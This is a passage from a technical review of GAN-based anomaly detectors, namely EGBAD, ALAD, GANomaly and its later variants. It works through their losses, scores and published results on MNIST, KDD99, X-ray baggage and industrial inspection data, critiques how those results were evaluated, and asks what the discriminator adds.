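This is about 0.7 when D is 0.5 and rises to 4.6 when D is 0.01, so it penalises pairs that D attributes to the generator. The *feature-matching* version compares activations f from the discriminator's last hidden layer:

L_D(x) = ‖f(x, E(x)) − f(G(E(x)), E(x))‖₁

Both pairs contain the same latent vector, so any difference in the features is due to the difference between the input and its reconstruction.

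For the MNIST test, each digit in turn served as the anomaly and the other nine as normal data. The models trained on 80% of the normal images and were tested on the remaining 20% plus all images of the anomalous digit. EGBAD had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) than AnoGAN and clearly outperformed a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder with random latent vectors. The feature-matching version did better than the cross-entropy version. Only the comparison with AnoGAN was run under matched conditions, because the results for the variational autoencoder came from an earlier paper.

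The split makes these AUPRC values higher than they would be on the full dataset. With about 7,000 images per digit, the test set contains about 12,600 normal images and 7,000 anomalies, so random guessing scores about 0.36 instead of 0.1.

EGBAD's clearest advantage over AnoGAN is speed. A batch of MNIST images took AnoGAN around 7 seconds and EGBAD less than 10 milliseconds. On the two datasets Zenati and colleagues used, EGBAD was roughly 700 to 900 times faster. It is faster because it replaces AnoGAN's search with an encoder, so f-AnoGAN, which trains its encoder separately, has this advantage too.

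### Reversed labels in KDD99

The second dataset was KDD99, a collection of network connections. Zenati and colleagues used the common 10% version, which has 494,021 connections with 41 features each. Encoding categories such as the network protocol turns the 41 features into 121 numbers.

Attacks make up most of the dataset, so Zenati and colleagues followed earlier papers in treating them as the normal data and ordinary traffic as the anomaly. The detector trains on the attacks in a random half of the dataset and then has to pick out ordinary connections in the other half. A high score shows that the model can separate the two groups, but not that a detector trained on ordinary traffic would notice a new kind of attack, which is what a network operator would want to know.

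The usual measure for KDD99 is the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Calculating it requires a threshold, and the researchers flagged the 20% of connections with the highest anomaly scores. This is almost exactly the true share of anomalies, which works out to 19.7% from ALAD's published precision and recall. An operator would not normally know this share in advance.

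EGBAD reached an F1 of 0.937 with the cross-entropy version and 0.906 with feature matching, whereas feature matching did better on MNIST. The best competing method, DAGMM, fits a density model to an autoencoder's latent vectors and reconstruction errors. It also reached 0.937, and EGBAD's result varied by 0.044 between runs, so the two methods performed about equally well. The paper lists an F1 of 0.887 for AnoGAN with feature matching, but this must be wrong, because an average precision of 0.879 and an average recall of 0.830 allow an F1 of at most 0.854.

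Di Mattia and colleagues later obtained an F1 of 0.949 with their own implementation of EGBAD. This figure is probably optimistic because they reported the best result from several configurations. They also found that EGBAD's published code lacked an activation function in the encoder's first layer and that adding one made the results worse, so these scores can depend heavily on details unrelated to the method's rationale.

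High F1 scores on KDD99 are also easy to overrate. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, show that F1 depends heavily on the share of anomalies in the test set and advise against using it to compare detectors. For instance, ALAD's KDD99 results correspond to catching 96% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 1.4%. If anomalies made up 2% of the test set instead of 19.7%, the same rates would give an F1 of only about 0.72. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2022) found that ALAD's F1 fell from 0.856 to 0.615 when the class to be detected changed, and concluded that KDD99 is trivial for anomaly detection.

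### ALAD: two more discriminators

ALAD, by largely the same group as EGBAD, is meant to fix the poor reconstructions of BiGANs. It keeps the discriminator of pairs, now called D_xz, and adds one discriminator that compares images and another that compares latent vectors.

The image discriminator D_xx comes from *ALICE*. It receives either an image paired with itself, (x, x), or an image paired with its reconstruction, (x, G(E(x))), and learns to tell which it is:

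V_xx = E[log D_xx(x, x)] + E[log(1 − D_xx(x, G(E(x))))]

The discriminator can detect a reconstruction from any visible difference between the two images in a pair, so the encoder and generator can fool it only by reproducing x. The pair must include the original image. When Li and colleagues gave a discriminator only the reconstructions of car photographs, the model produced realistic cars that were not faithful copies. A squared pixel error kept the copies closer to the originals but tended to blur them.

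*ALICE* justifies the extra discriminator in terms of *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty about x once z is known. In the example with two images, this uncertainty is one bit when δ is 0.5 and zero when δ is 0 or 1. Li and colleagues prove that a reconstruction loss is an upper bound on this uncertainty, so reducing the loss also pushes the model towards solutions in which each latent vector corresponds to one image.

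ALAD's own addition, D_zz, applies the same idea to latent vectors:

V_zz = E[log D_zz(z, z)] + E[log(1 − D_zz(z, E(G(z))))]

Training optimizes all three adversarial objectives at once, as the sum V_xz + V_xx + V_zz. The image discriminator is probably the more important addition for detecting anomalies, because the anomaly score depends on reconstructed images. In the construction of Arora and colleagues, the latent vectors would pass the D_zz test perfectly even though the reconstructed images were wrong.

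ALAD therefore has to train five networks against one another, which is often unstable. In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise AnoGAN and GANomaly for this instability, though both have fewer networks. ALAD counters the problem with *spectral normalisation*, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A normalised layer can't enlarge the difference between two inputs, which limits how abruptly the discriminator's output can change. The gradient penalty in f-AnoGAN's Wasserstein GAN has a similar purpose. ALAD also applies spectral normalisation to the encoder.

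Once training is complete, ALAD scores a new input x as follows:

1. Encode the input: z = E(x).
2. Reconstruct it: x̂ = G(z).
3. Give D_xx the pair (x, x̂) and record the activations f(x, x̂) of its last hidden layer.
4. Give D_xx the pair (x, x) and record f(x, x).
5. Add up the absolute differences: A(x) = ‖f(x, x) − f(x, x̂)‖₁.

The other two discriminators are not used in scoring. *Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* argues that pixel differences are a noisy measure, since two images can look alike and still differ at many pixels. It avoids the output of D_xx because, after ideal training, D_xx could not distinguish reconstructions from originals, so its output would be uninformative. The paper's comparison of several scores supports scoring with features on some datasets but not all.

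### ALAD's results

"Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection" tests ALAD on two tabular and two image datasets. It compares ALAD with several methods, including *Isolation Forest* with default settings. Isolation Forest is a classic method that doesn't use neural networks. It splits the data repeatedly at random values of random features and flags points that become isolated after only a few splits.

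| Dataset | Measure | ALAD | Isolation Forest | AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | F1 | 0.950 | 0.929 | at most 0.854 |
| Arrhythmia | F1 | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.424 |
| SVHN | AUROC | 0.575 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.607 | 0.603 | 0.595 |

On KDD99, with the labels reversed as before, ALAD improved on EGBAD's F1 of 0.937, and its score varied much less between runs, by about 0.002 instead of 0.044. Some of the other methods may be stronger than the ALAD paper suggests, because it took their results from earlier publications. It lists an F1 of at most 0.740 for one of them, the energy-based model DSEBM. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) trained six detectors on ordinary network traffic and did not reproduce ALAD's large lead over DSEBM, obtaining 0.96 for DSEBM and 0.947 for ALAD, though its set-up was different.

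Arrhythmia is a small medical dataset of 452 records with 274 features each. Rare classes, which make up 15% of the records, count as anomalies. The published precision and recall fit a test set with 32 anomalies, of which ALAD caught 17 on average and Isolation Forest 17.5, a negligible difference. ALAD's score of 0.515 also matches the paper's result elsewhere for a version without D_zz, while the complete model scores 0.497 there. The researchers suggest that the dataset is too small for neural networks, which seems plausible.

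In ALAD's image tests, one class was normal and the other nine were anomalies, the reverse of EGBAD's MNIST tests, where one digit was the anomaly. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with one class per digit, ALAD had the highest AUROC of the six detectors compared, but its score of 0.575 is close to chance and too low to be useful in practice.

The CIFAR-10 result is also near chance, and ALAD had no meaningful lead. It beat Isolation Forest by about 0.005 and the better version of DSEBM by 0.0001, while its standard deviation, which mostly reflects differences between classes, was 0.12. A small lead could still be meaningful if it were consistent, since every detector faced the same ten classes, but ALAD came first on only five. It did badly when cars were the normal class, partly because it also reconstructed trucks and ships fairly well. The paper describes ALAD as state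 of the art on images, which is true only in the sense that its competitors did badly too.

ALAD was about 1,000 times faster than AnoGAN on both image datasets, taking 10.5 milliseconds instead of more than 10 seconds for 32 images. It was about 900 times faster on KDD99 but only 30 times faster on Arrhythmia.

Researchers still use BiGAN-type detectors as baselines. *SAGEGAN* (2026) compares a new malware detector with eight older GAN models, including f-AnoGAN and GANomaly. Of the older models that combine an encoder with a generator, ECBiGAN, a descendant of BiGAN, came closest to the new detector.

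## How does GANomaly detect anomalies by encoding an image twice?

GANomaly combines adversarial training with a direct reconstruction error, which a BiGAN lacks. It encodes an image as a latent vector, reconstructs the image from that vector, and then encodes the reconstruction. It flags the image if the two latent vectors differ too much. Akcay and colleagues wanted to avoid AnoGAN's slow search and train everything in one stage.

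### Four networks and three losses

An image x passes through three networks in turn:

1. The encoder G_E compresses the image to a latent vector, z = G_E(x).
2. The decoder G_D reconstructs the image from that vector, x̂ = G_D(z).
3. A second encoder E compresses the reconstruction, ẑ = E(x̂).

The second encoder has the same layers as the first but its own weights. A discriminator D learns to tell real images from reconstructions.

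GANomaly's generator is an autoencoder made up of an encoder, G_E, and a decoder, G_D. During training, it decodes only latent vectors encoded from real normal images, whereas a standard GAN generates images from random latent vectors.

Training reduces three losses, each averaged over the normal images. The *adversarial loss* compares the discriminator features f of the image and its reconstruction:

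L_adv = ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖₂

The generator therefore learns from the discriminator's inner activations and not from its verdict of real or fake, because earlier research had found that this makes GAN training more stable. The *contextual loss* adds up the absolute pixel differences:

L_con = ‖x − x̂‖₁

Akcay and colleagues chose absolute differences over squared ones because they give less blurry images. The *encoder loss* is the distance between the two latent vectors:

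L_enc = ‖z − ẑ‖₂

The complete objective for the generator and the second encoder is

L = L_adv + 50 L_con + L_enc

These weights of 1, 50 and 1 gave the highest AUROC on MNIST with 2 as the anomalous digit, as did a latent vector of 100 numbers. The encoder loss, which later becomes the anomaly score, has a fiftieth of the contextual loss's weight, although its influence also depends on the typical size of each loss.

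### Why the two latent vectors should differ for an anomaly

Akcay and colleagues hypothesise that the first encoder can still record an anomaly in z, but that the decoder cannot reproduce it, having learned to produce only normal images. The reconstruction then lacks the anomaly, and so does its latent vector ẑ. The anomaly score is the total difference between the two vectors:

A(x) = ‖z − ẑ‖₁

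Suppose each latent vector has three numbers. A harmless bag has z = (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and ẑ = (0.7, −0.2, 0.5), so its score is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. A bag with a pistol has z = (0.9, 1.4, −0.6), but the decoder leaves out the pistol and the second encoder returns ẑ = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The score is 0.2 + 1.3 + 0.8 = 2.3, and a threshold of 1 would flag only the bag with the pistol.

The score does not compare the image with its reconstruction directly. Since x̂ and ẑ both follow from z, it can be written as

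A(x) = ‖z − E(G_D(z))‖₁

Two images with the same z therefore get the same score, however different they look. The score is high only if E fails to recover z from the decoder's output. This is more likely when z is unlike the latent vectors of normal images, because the networks were not trained on such vectors.

GANomaly can miss an anomaly whose latent vector could also belong to a normal image. In the AnoGAN example, normal images have three pixels of the same grey. Suppose the first encoder outputs the average of the three pixels, the decoder sets all three pixels to that value, and the second encoder outputs that value again. All three losses are then zero on normal images. The anomaly (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) has z ≈ 0.43, its reconstruction is uniformly grey, and ẑ equals z. GANomaly therefore gives it a score of zero, although the reconstruction is visibly wrong and AnoGAN's search would give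 it 0.7.

Li and colleagues make a related criticism in their 2025 paper on flow matching, arguing that a score based only on the latent difference is vulnerable to ambiguous reconstructions and to *representation collapse*, in which the encoder gives different images nearly the same latent vector. The contextual loss discourages complete collapse, since the decoder could not reproduce varied images from one vector. However, the encoder can still discard details that barely affect the pixel error, such as a thin blade.

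The decoder may also fail in the opposite way, by reproducing an anomaly it has never seen, as it did with the digit 2 on MNIST.

### Scaling the scores

Before evaluating the detector, Akcay and colleagues rescale the scores so that the lowest score in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

s′ = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

For a test set with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3, this scaling gives 0, 0.14 and 1. If a fourth image with a score of 8.6 is added, the third image's scaled score drops from 1 to 0.25. Scaling preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

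The scaling matters when a detector is in use. An airport scanner handles bags one at a time, so the highest score of the day is not available in advance. An operator would have to fix s_min and s_max from earlier data or, more simply, set the threshold on the unscaled scores. The paper describes the range from 0 to 1 as "probabilistic", but a scaled score of 0.25 does not mean a 25% chance of an anomaly.

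### Results on X-ray images

GANomaly's main test used two X-ray datasets. In the university baggage dataset, just over half of the patches show knives, guns or gun parts. Akcay and colleagues cut the 107,472 normal patches from full X-ray images with an overlapping sliding window. They trained on 80% of these, so the test set had about 21,500 normal patches and nearly six times as many anomalous ones. The other dataset, from the UK government, contains 67,672 images of harmless baggage and parcels and 4,680 images of expertly concealed firearms. All images were 64×64 pixels.

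| AUROC for | GANomaly | EGBAD | AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed firearms | 0.882 | 0.712 | 0.703 |
| Baggage, overall | 0.643 | 0.597 | 0.569 |
| Baggage, guns | 0.747 | 0.614 | 0.598 |
| Baggage, gun parts | 0.662 | 0.591 | 0.511 |
| Baggage, knives | 0.520 | 0.587 | 0.599 |

The AUROC of 0.882 on concealed firearms is GANomaly's best result and far above those of the other methods compared. The harmless images in that dataset come from commercial screening operations, while experts prepared the concealed firearms. The two groups might therefore differ in other ways, such as how the bags were packed, which could make the firearms easier to detect.

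The baggage results are much weaker. For knives, GANomaly performs close to chance and worse than both methods it is compared with. Akcay and colleagues call the three knife results comparable and suggest that the knife's simple shape leads to overfitting and false positives. That explanation is hard to follow, since the model never trains on knives and all three weapon types are compared with normal patches. A thin blade may change too little of the patch to affect the latent vector much.

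The paper's text gives GANomaly's overall AUROC on baggage as 0.666, but its table gives 0.643. The table is probably right, because 0.643 is exactly the average of the AUROCs for the three weapon types. This average gives gun parts the same weight as knives, although the dataset has nearly five times as many knife patches. Weighting each type by its number of patches lowers GANomaly's AUROC to about 0.620, compared with 0.598 for EGBAD and 0.589 for AnoGAN, and halves its lead over EGBAD.

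GANomaly also scored highest for every digit on MNIST and every class on CIFAR-10 when that class was treated as anomalous and the other nine as normal. However, the MNIST comparison is doubtful because Akcay and colleagues took the other methods' results from the EGBAD paper, which measured AUPRC, but describe their own as AUROC. On all datasets they used the standard training procedure of an early convolutional GAN, as AnoGAN and EGBAD had done, so GANomaly's advantage on the X-ray images does not come from a more advanced type of GAN.

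GANomaly was also the fastest of the three, taking 2.2 to 2.8 milliseconds, while EGBAD took about 9 milliseconds and AnoGAN just over 7 seconds. These times are probably for a batch of images, since those for EGBAD and AnoGAN match the batch times in the EGBAD paper. Like GANomaly, EGBAD avoids AnoGAN's search, so differences in network size or software may explain much of the speed difference between GANomaly and EGBAD.

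### Skip-GANomaly

A year later, the same three researchers published *Skip-GANomaly* (Akçay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon, 2019), a new version with *skip connections*, which pass the output of each encoder layer directly to the decoder layer of the same size. These connections improve the reconstruction of normal images by letting fine detail bypass the latent vector.

Instead of a second encoder, the new version uses the activations f of the discriminator's last convolutional layer as the latent representations of the image and its reconstruction. The generator also learns from the discriminator's real-or-fake output, as in an ordinary GAN. The adversarial, contextual and latent losses have weights of 1, 40 and 1.

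The score returns to the structure used in AnoGAN and EGBAD:

A(x) = λ R(x) + (1 − λ) L(x)

R(x) measures the pixel differences between x and x̂, L(x) measures the difference between f(x) and f(x̂), and λ sets their relative weight. Unlike GANomaly's score, this one compares the input directly with its reconstruction. In the three-pixel example, R(x) alone would give the anomaly a positive score.

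On the baggage patches, the AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.972 for guns, from 0.662 to 0.945 for gun parts and from 0.520 to 0.904 for knives, but only from 0.882 to 0.903 for concealed firearms. The results on CIFAR-10 varied widely. With cars as the anomaly, the AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.953, and it also exceeded 0.9 with frogs and trucks. It fell slightly with dogs, and with birds it fell from 0.510 to 0.448, which is worse than guessing.

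The large gains on baggage are hard to attribute to one change, because the researchers altered the connections, the latent representation, the adversarial loss and the score at the same time. They also kept the network weights from the point when performance began to fall, which would make the results optimistic if they measured that performance on the test anomalies.

The skip connections also undermine the original hypothesis. Akçay and colleagues observe that the new model reproduces both normal and abnormal objects, probably because the connections carry the objects' details straight to the decoder. They conclude that the model detects anomalies through the discriminator features, where the image and its reconstruction still differ.

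### Changing the loss for cargo inspection

The anomaly detection library Anomalib still includes GANomaly, and researchers continue to modify it. *Detecting Anomalies using Generative Adversarial Networks on Images* (2022) connects the encoder and decoder through blocks of densely linked layers and adds spectral normalisation, which ALAD also uses. Three studies from 2026 change different parts of the method.

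Alotaibi and Nasrabadi (2026), in *Enhancing GANomaly-Based Anomaly Detection for X-Ray Cargo Inspection*, kept the latent score but changed how the model learns to reconstruct images. They argue that pixel differences mostly reflect brightness and miss structural changes in cluttered cargo. They replaced the contextual loss with a *perceptual loss*, which compares the activations φ of a layer in VGG16, a network already trained on ordinary photographs:

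L_perc = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̂)‖₁

The calculation resembles GANomaly's feature matching, except that VGG16 stays fixed during training while GANomaly's discriminator changes. The model trained on 40,000 normal patches of 256×256 pixels from X-ray images of containers and trucks. The test set had 12,000 normal patches and 11,264 anomalous ones, each centred on the largest marked anomaly in its image.

The original GANomaly reached an AUROC of 0.718. A perceptual loss from a middle layer of VGG16 raised this to 0.755, a deeper layer gave 0.722, and a shallower one lowered it to 0.698. Combining features from several layers did not help, giving 0.716. Replacing the first encoder with ResNet50, a much deeper network, gave 0.731 with the original loss and 0.752 with the best perceptual loss.

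Alotaibi and Nasrabadi suggest that shallow layers respond to textures that vary even in normal cargo, while deep layers are too abstract to separate small anomalies. The explanation is plausible, but they trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much of the 0.037 gain over the original is due to chance. Picking the best of several versions on the test set also tends to exaggerate the gain.

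Even the best version makes too many errors for practical use. At the chosen threshold, it caught 77% of the anomalous patches but also flagged 4,415 of the 12,000 normal ones, a false alarm rate of 37%. The original caught 63%, and its precision implies a false alarm rate of about 33%. If only one patch in 1,000 contained an anomaly, the new version would raise about 480 false alarms for every anomaly it caught. The researchers also chose the threshold using the test results, so performance on new cargo could be worse.

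### Changing the score on a pharmaceutical production line

Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, built a detector for strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials. Their system keeps the encoder-decoder-encoder training and the latent loss but drops the latent score. It scores each patch by

A(x) = 1 − SSIM(x, x̂)

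The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. This score requires only the input and its reconstruction, so the second encoder is unused after training.

The researchers were concerned that GANomaly often reproduces defects along with the rest of the image, so during training they covered parts of most images with *Perlin noise*, irregular cloud-like patterns, and required the network to restore the clean original. This discourages the network from copying its input. The idea comes from DRÆM, another defect detector, by way of the group's earlier design, *GRD-Net* (Ferrari, Fraccaroli and Lamma, 2026). That design followed the GANomaly part with a second network that learned to outline the artificial defects. The vial system omits this second network because the factory needs only a decision for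 each patch and a rough map of the defect.

The 2,815,200 training patches came from only 782 strips, each photographed many times. Photographing the strips in motion helped the model learn that bubbles and droplets are normal. In use, the machine examines 60 patches per strip and rejects the strip if any patch scores above the threshold for its region of the vial. The researchers chose these thresholds using a separate set of normal and defective samples.

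The final test used 141 defective and 120 normal products. The client required the machine to do at least as well as human inspectors, and counted a product as correctly classified only if the machine was right in at least seven of ten inspections. Under this rule, the machine classified 96.4% of products correctly, with similar rates for defective and normal products. It also kept to the line's limit of 500 milliseconds between acquisitions.

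One of the published examples fits GANomaly's original hypothesis well. The network reconstructed a burn on a vial as a bubble, because bubbles were common in its training images, and the difference between the input and the reconstruction revealed the defect. Ferrari and colleagues did not compare the system with any other detector, so the overall result provides little evidence about the value of the GANomaly design. A plain autoencoder with the same noise and the same score might have done equally well.

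### Adding a memory of normal images

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCLR-GANomaly*, also replaced the latent score. They inspect resin cut-off wheels, the thin abrasive discs used to cut metal, whose defects range from specks of contamination to displaced reinforcing mesh. They argue that a single latent difference cannot capture such varied defects, and combine three measurements:

- The *pixel error* divides the image into small regions at four sizes and takes the largest average difference between image and reconstruction in any region. A small defect therefore does not disappear in an average over the whole image.
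- The *feature difference* compares the discriminator features of the image and its reconstruction. Before adversarial training, the discriminator learns to give similar features to altered versions of the same normal image and different features to different images.
- The *memory comparison* stores the features of up to 1,000 normal images and measures how closely a new image resembles the ten most similar ones. It does not use the reconstruction.

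A small additional network sets the weight of each measurement for each image. The model trained on 360 normal images, and the test set contained 150 normal and 990 defective ones. Each series of images taken consecutively under unchanged conditions went into a single subset, which reduces the risk of near-copies appearing in both training and test data. The results are averages over five training runs.

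| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original GANomaly | 0.868 |
| Pixel error only | 0.891 |
| Feature difference only | 0.898 |
| Memory comparison only | 0.921 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.975 |
| All three, weights set for each image | 0.995 |

Each of the three measurements alone did better than the original GANomaly, and the best of them does not depend on reconstruction. Combining them improved the results further, which supports the argument that they detect different defects. The false alarm rate fell from 12.7% to 1.2%, although with 150 normal test images the new rate is only about two false alarms per run.

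The gain from setting the weights for each image is harder to explain. The weighting network trains only on normal images, with an objective that favours low scores and balanced average weights. This training does not directly encourage it to emphasise the measurement that responds most strongly to a defect, although Song and colleagues show examples where it does.

They also compared the new method with PatchCore, which stores features of normal image patches from a network already trained on other images and measures how far new patches are from the stored ones. On the cut-off wheels, PatchCore scored 0.984, slightly below the new method's 0.995. On MVTec AD, a public collection of images of 15 kinds of products and materials, PatchCore did better, scoring 0.987 against 0.948 for the new method and 0.730 for the original GANomaly. The detectors used different divisions of the MVTec AD images,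 so small differences mean little, but the new method clearly improved on GANomaly and still fell short of PatchCore.

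## What does the discriminator add?

Every detector described so far trains with a discriminator, and most also use its features in the anomaly score. In theory, an ideally trained discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input, which is useless for scoring, and in AnoGAN's retinal test the output alone reached an AUROC of only 0.72. Yet scores based on its inner features often work well. Han, Chen and Liu (2021), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, describe this as a gap between theory and practice and try to close it.

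The discriminator's features can vary even when its output is constant. Its last layer computes the output from the features h as w·h + b, with the same weights w and offset b for every input. Suppose w = (1, 1) and b = 0, an input has the features (1, 3), and its reconstruction has (2, 2). Both outputs are 4, but the features differ by a total of 2. A feature-based score can therefore detect differences that do not change the output. This does not explain why the features should respond to anomalies, which never appear in training.

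### What a discriminator learns from a finite training set

The 0.5 result assumes that the discriminator trains on the full distribution of normal data. In practice it trains on a finite set of examples x₁, …, x_N. A generator with a continuous range of outputs cannot match a finite set exactly, so some difference always remains for the discriminator to learn.

Han and colleagues work out what it learns in a Wasserstein GAN, the type used in f-AnoGAN, where the discriminator D must meet the condition that its output never changes faster than its input. Let S be the generator's *support*, the set of examples it can produce. Their theorem gives the best discriminator at every x in S:

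D*(x) = max over i of [D*(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖]

Training pushes D down on generated examples, but the condition lets D fall below its value at each training example by no more than the distance to that example. D*(x) is therefore at least D*(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖ for every i, and so at least the largest of these bounds. By the triangle inequality, a function equal to this largest bound everywhere in S also meets the condition, so D can reach the bound at all points in S at once. Values of D outside S and the training set do not affect the objective.

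In a one-dimensional example, the training points are 0 and 4, D* equals 1 at both, and the generator produces numbers between −1 and 5. Then D*(1) = max(1 − 1, 1 − 3) = 0, and D*(2) = −1. Between −1 and 5, D* falls steadily with the distance to the nearest training point, so −D* is a sensible anomaly score. At 10, only the limit on the slope applies. Since D*(5) = 0 and 10 is five units further on, D(10) may be anything from −5 to 5. If it is 5, this distant outlier looks more normal than the training points, where D* is only 1.

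The theorem therefore explains why a discriminator can detect some anomalies but does not guarantee that it detects the rest. Han and colleagues argue that flawed generated images act as example anomalies during training. A generator trained on clothing, for example, may produce shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, and the discriminator learns to give these a low value. But most anomalies lie outside S, and the further they are from it, the less the theorem restricts the values the discriminator gives them.

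The example also shows a risk of overfitting. A new point at 1 gets a lower value than the training points even though it is normal. A real network has far less freedom than the theorem allows, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

Han and colleagues explain the success of feature-based scores in a similar way. The encoder loses whatever makes an anomaly unusual, so the reconstruction looks normal. The discriminator gives the anomaly and its reconstruction very different outputs. Since the output is a linear function of the features, the features must differ too. This argument works only if the discriminator gives the anomaly an unusual value, which the theorem does not guarantee outside S.

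### Keeping the generator away from the normal data

If generated images stand in for anomalies during training, a perfect generator would supply no useful ones. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2018) describes how detection changes as the generator improves. At first the generator produces near-random images, and the discriminator learns only a loose boundary around the normal data. The boundary tightens as the images improve. Once they match the normal data, the discriminator's output approaches 0.5 and detection gets worse again.

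Their remedy changes the generator's loss to

‖E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]‖ − a KL(p_data, p̃_G)

where f stands for the discriminator features and p̃_G is the generator's distribution with a little noise added. The first term draws generated images towards the normal data on average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is large when p̃_G gives normal data a low probability, so subtracting it rewards the generator for staying off the data, and a sets the strength of this reward. On toy data shaped like circles and moons, many generated points then landed just outside the data instead of on it.

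Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with one normal class at a time, using only the discriminator's output as the anomaly score. The new term raised the average AUROC from 0.647 to 0.657, with gains in seven of the ten classes. Averaging the rescaled outputs of several independently trained discriminators raised it to 0.687, so most of the improvement came from averaging. A plain autoencoder scored 0.615 and Isolation Forest 0.641. The researchers repeated each experiment 80 times but recorded the best performance on a small held-out set in each run, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates during training.

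### Discriminators disagree about unfamiliar inputs

In *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection*, Choi and Jang (2018) show that where there is neither real nor generated data, a discriminator's output depends on the path its training happened to take. They trained four GANs on points from a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, then trained each discriminator for another 10,000 steps to make sure it had converged. Each discriminator learned a different boundary, and none enclosed the data.

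The same freedom offers a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Independently trained discriminators should agree near the data and disagree elsewhere, so the variance of their outputs can serve as an anomaly score. In the toy experiment, the low-variance region surrounded the data. Choi and Jang then compared this variance with the output of a single discriminator on images, using Wasserstein GANs:

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC, single discriminator | AUROC, variance |
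|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Pictures of clothing | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | Handwritten characters (Omniglot) | 0.527 | 0.812 |
| MNIST | Mirrored digits | 0.445 | 0.600 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.572 | 0.744 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.683 | 0.623 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that almost every image of Gaussian noise looked more normal than almost every digit. Uniform noise, which is just as meaningless, gave the opposite result. This is expected if the output far from the data is arbitrary, like D(10) in the one-dimensional case. Variance did better than a single discriminator on six of these seven tests, though it remained weak on mirrored digits, and it did worse on house numbers.

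Single discriminators trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, had an AUROC of 0 on both kinds of noise. The variance results for that dataset are less certain because the paper prints the same eight numbers for a score based on a variational autoencoder, so one of the two columns must be a copying error. Choi and Jang also found that models that estimate likelihoods can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to their own training data, so this kind of failure is not limited to discriminators.

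### Comparing the output, the features and the pixels

*Adversarially Learned Anomaly Detection* (ALAD) compares four scores on the same trained models. Two use only the input x and its reconstruction x̂; one is the sum of the absolute differences between them and the other is the Euclidean distance. The other two use the discriminator D_xx, which compares images with their reconstructions. One is the logarithm of the discriminator's output, and the other, ALAD's standard score, is based on the discriminator's features. The paper prints the output score as log D_xx(x, x̂), which would give good reconstructions the highest anomaly scores, so a minus sign is probably missing.

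| Score | KDD99 (F1) | Arrhythmia (F1) | SVHN (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences | 0.919 | 0.473 | 0.578 | 0.607 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.939 | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.601 |
| Discriminator's output | 0.929 | 0.382 | 0.504 | 0.540 |
| Discriminator features | 0.950 | 0.515 | 0.575 | 0.607 |

The discriminator's output did worst on three of the four datasets. On KDD99 it beat the absolute differences, but the result for absolute differences varied by 0.063 between runs, so that lead means little. The discriminator's features had an advantage only on tabular data. On Arrhythmia, they caught about 1.4 more anomalies out of 32 than absolute differences did. On KDD99, their clearest benefit was consistency between runs. On images, a plain pixel comparison did as well as the learned features, although avoiding noisy pixel differences was a main reason for using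 features.

All four scores use an encoder and generator trained against discriminators, so this comparison cannot show whether adversarial training improved the reconstructions. ALAD's ablations, which retrain the model without some of its parts, do not show this either, because even the simplest version keeps the discriminators D_xz and D_xx. The ablations remove only the latent discriminator D_zz and spectral normalisation. On SVHN, adding both parts raised the AUROC from 0.519 to 0.575, a larger effect than the choice between pixels and features. On CIFAR-10, adding D_zz alone lowered the AUROC from 0.570 to 0.536, while adding both raised it to 0.607. On KDD99, the simplest version did best, with an F1 of 0.955 against 0.950 for the full model.

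The discriminator's output can work well as an anomaly score if the task suits it. *Training Adversarial Discriminators for Cross-channel Abnormal Event Detection in Crowds* (2017) trains one GAN to predict optical flow, a map of motion, from video frames and another to predict frames from optical flow. At test time, it discards the generators and scores each scene with the two discriminators, reaching an AUROC of 0.955. The optical-flow discriminator alone reached 0.901 and the frame discriminator alone 0.816, so combining appearance and motion accounts for part of the success.

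### Training a discriminator to judge reconstructions

The performance of a detector that relies on the discriminator's output also depends on when training stops. In *Old is Gold*, Zaheer, Lee and colleagues (2020) combined a discriminator with a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise added to images. On UCSD Ped2, a surveillance video dataset, the AUROC was sometimes high but changed substantially from one pass through the training data to the next. If training stops too early, the autoencoder still reconstructs images poorly, and if it runs too long, the reconstructions become so realistic that the discriminator's output is unreliable. Without labelled anomalies, an operator would have no direct way to find a good stopping point.

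Their solution adds a second phase in which the generator is frozen and the discriminator learns to distinguish good reconstructions from bad ones. The good examples are real images and the trained generator's reconstructions. The bad ones come from two sources:

- A copy of the generator saved early in training, usually after the first pass, reconstructs normal images poorly.
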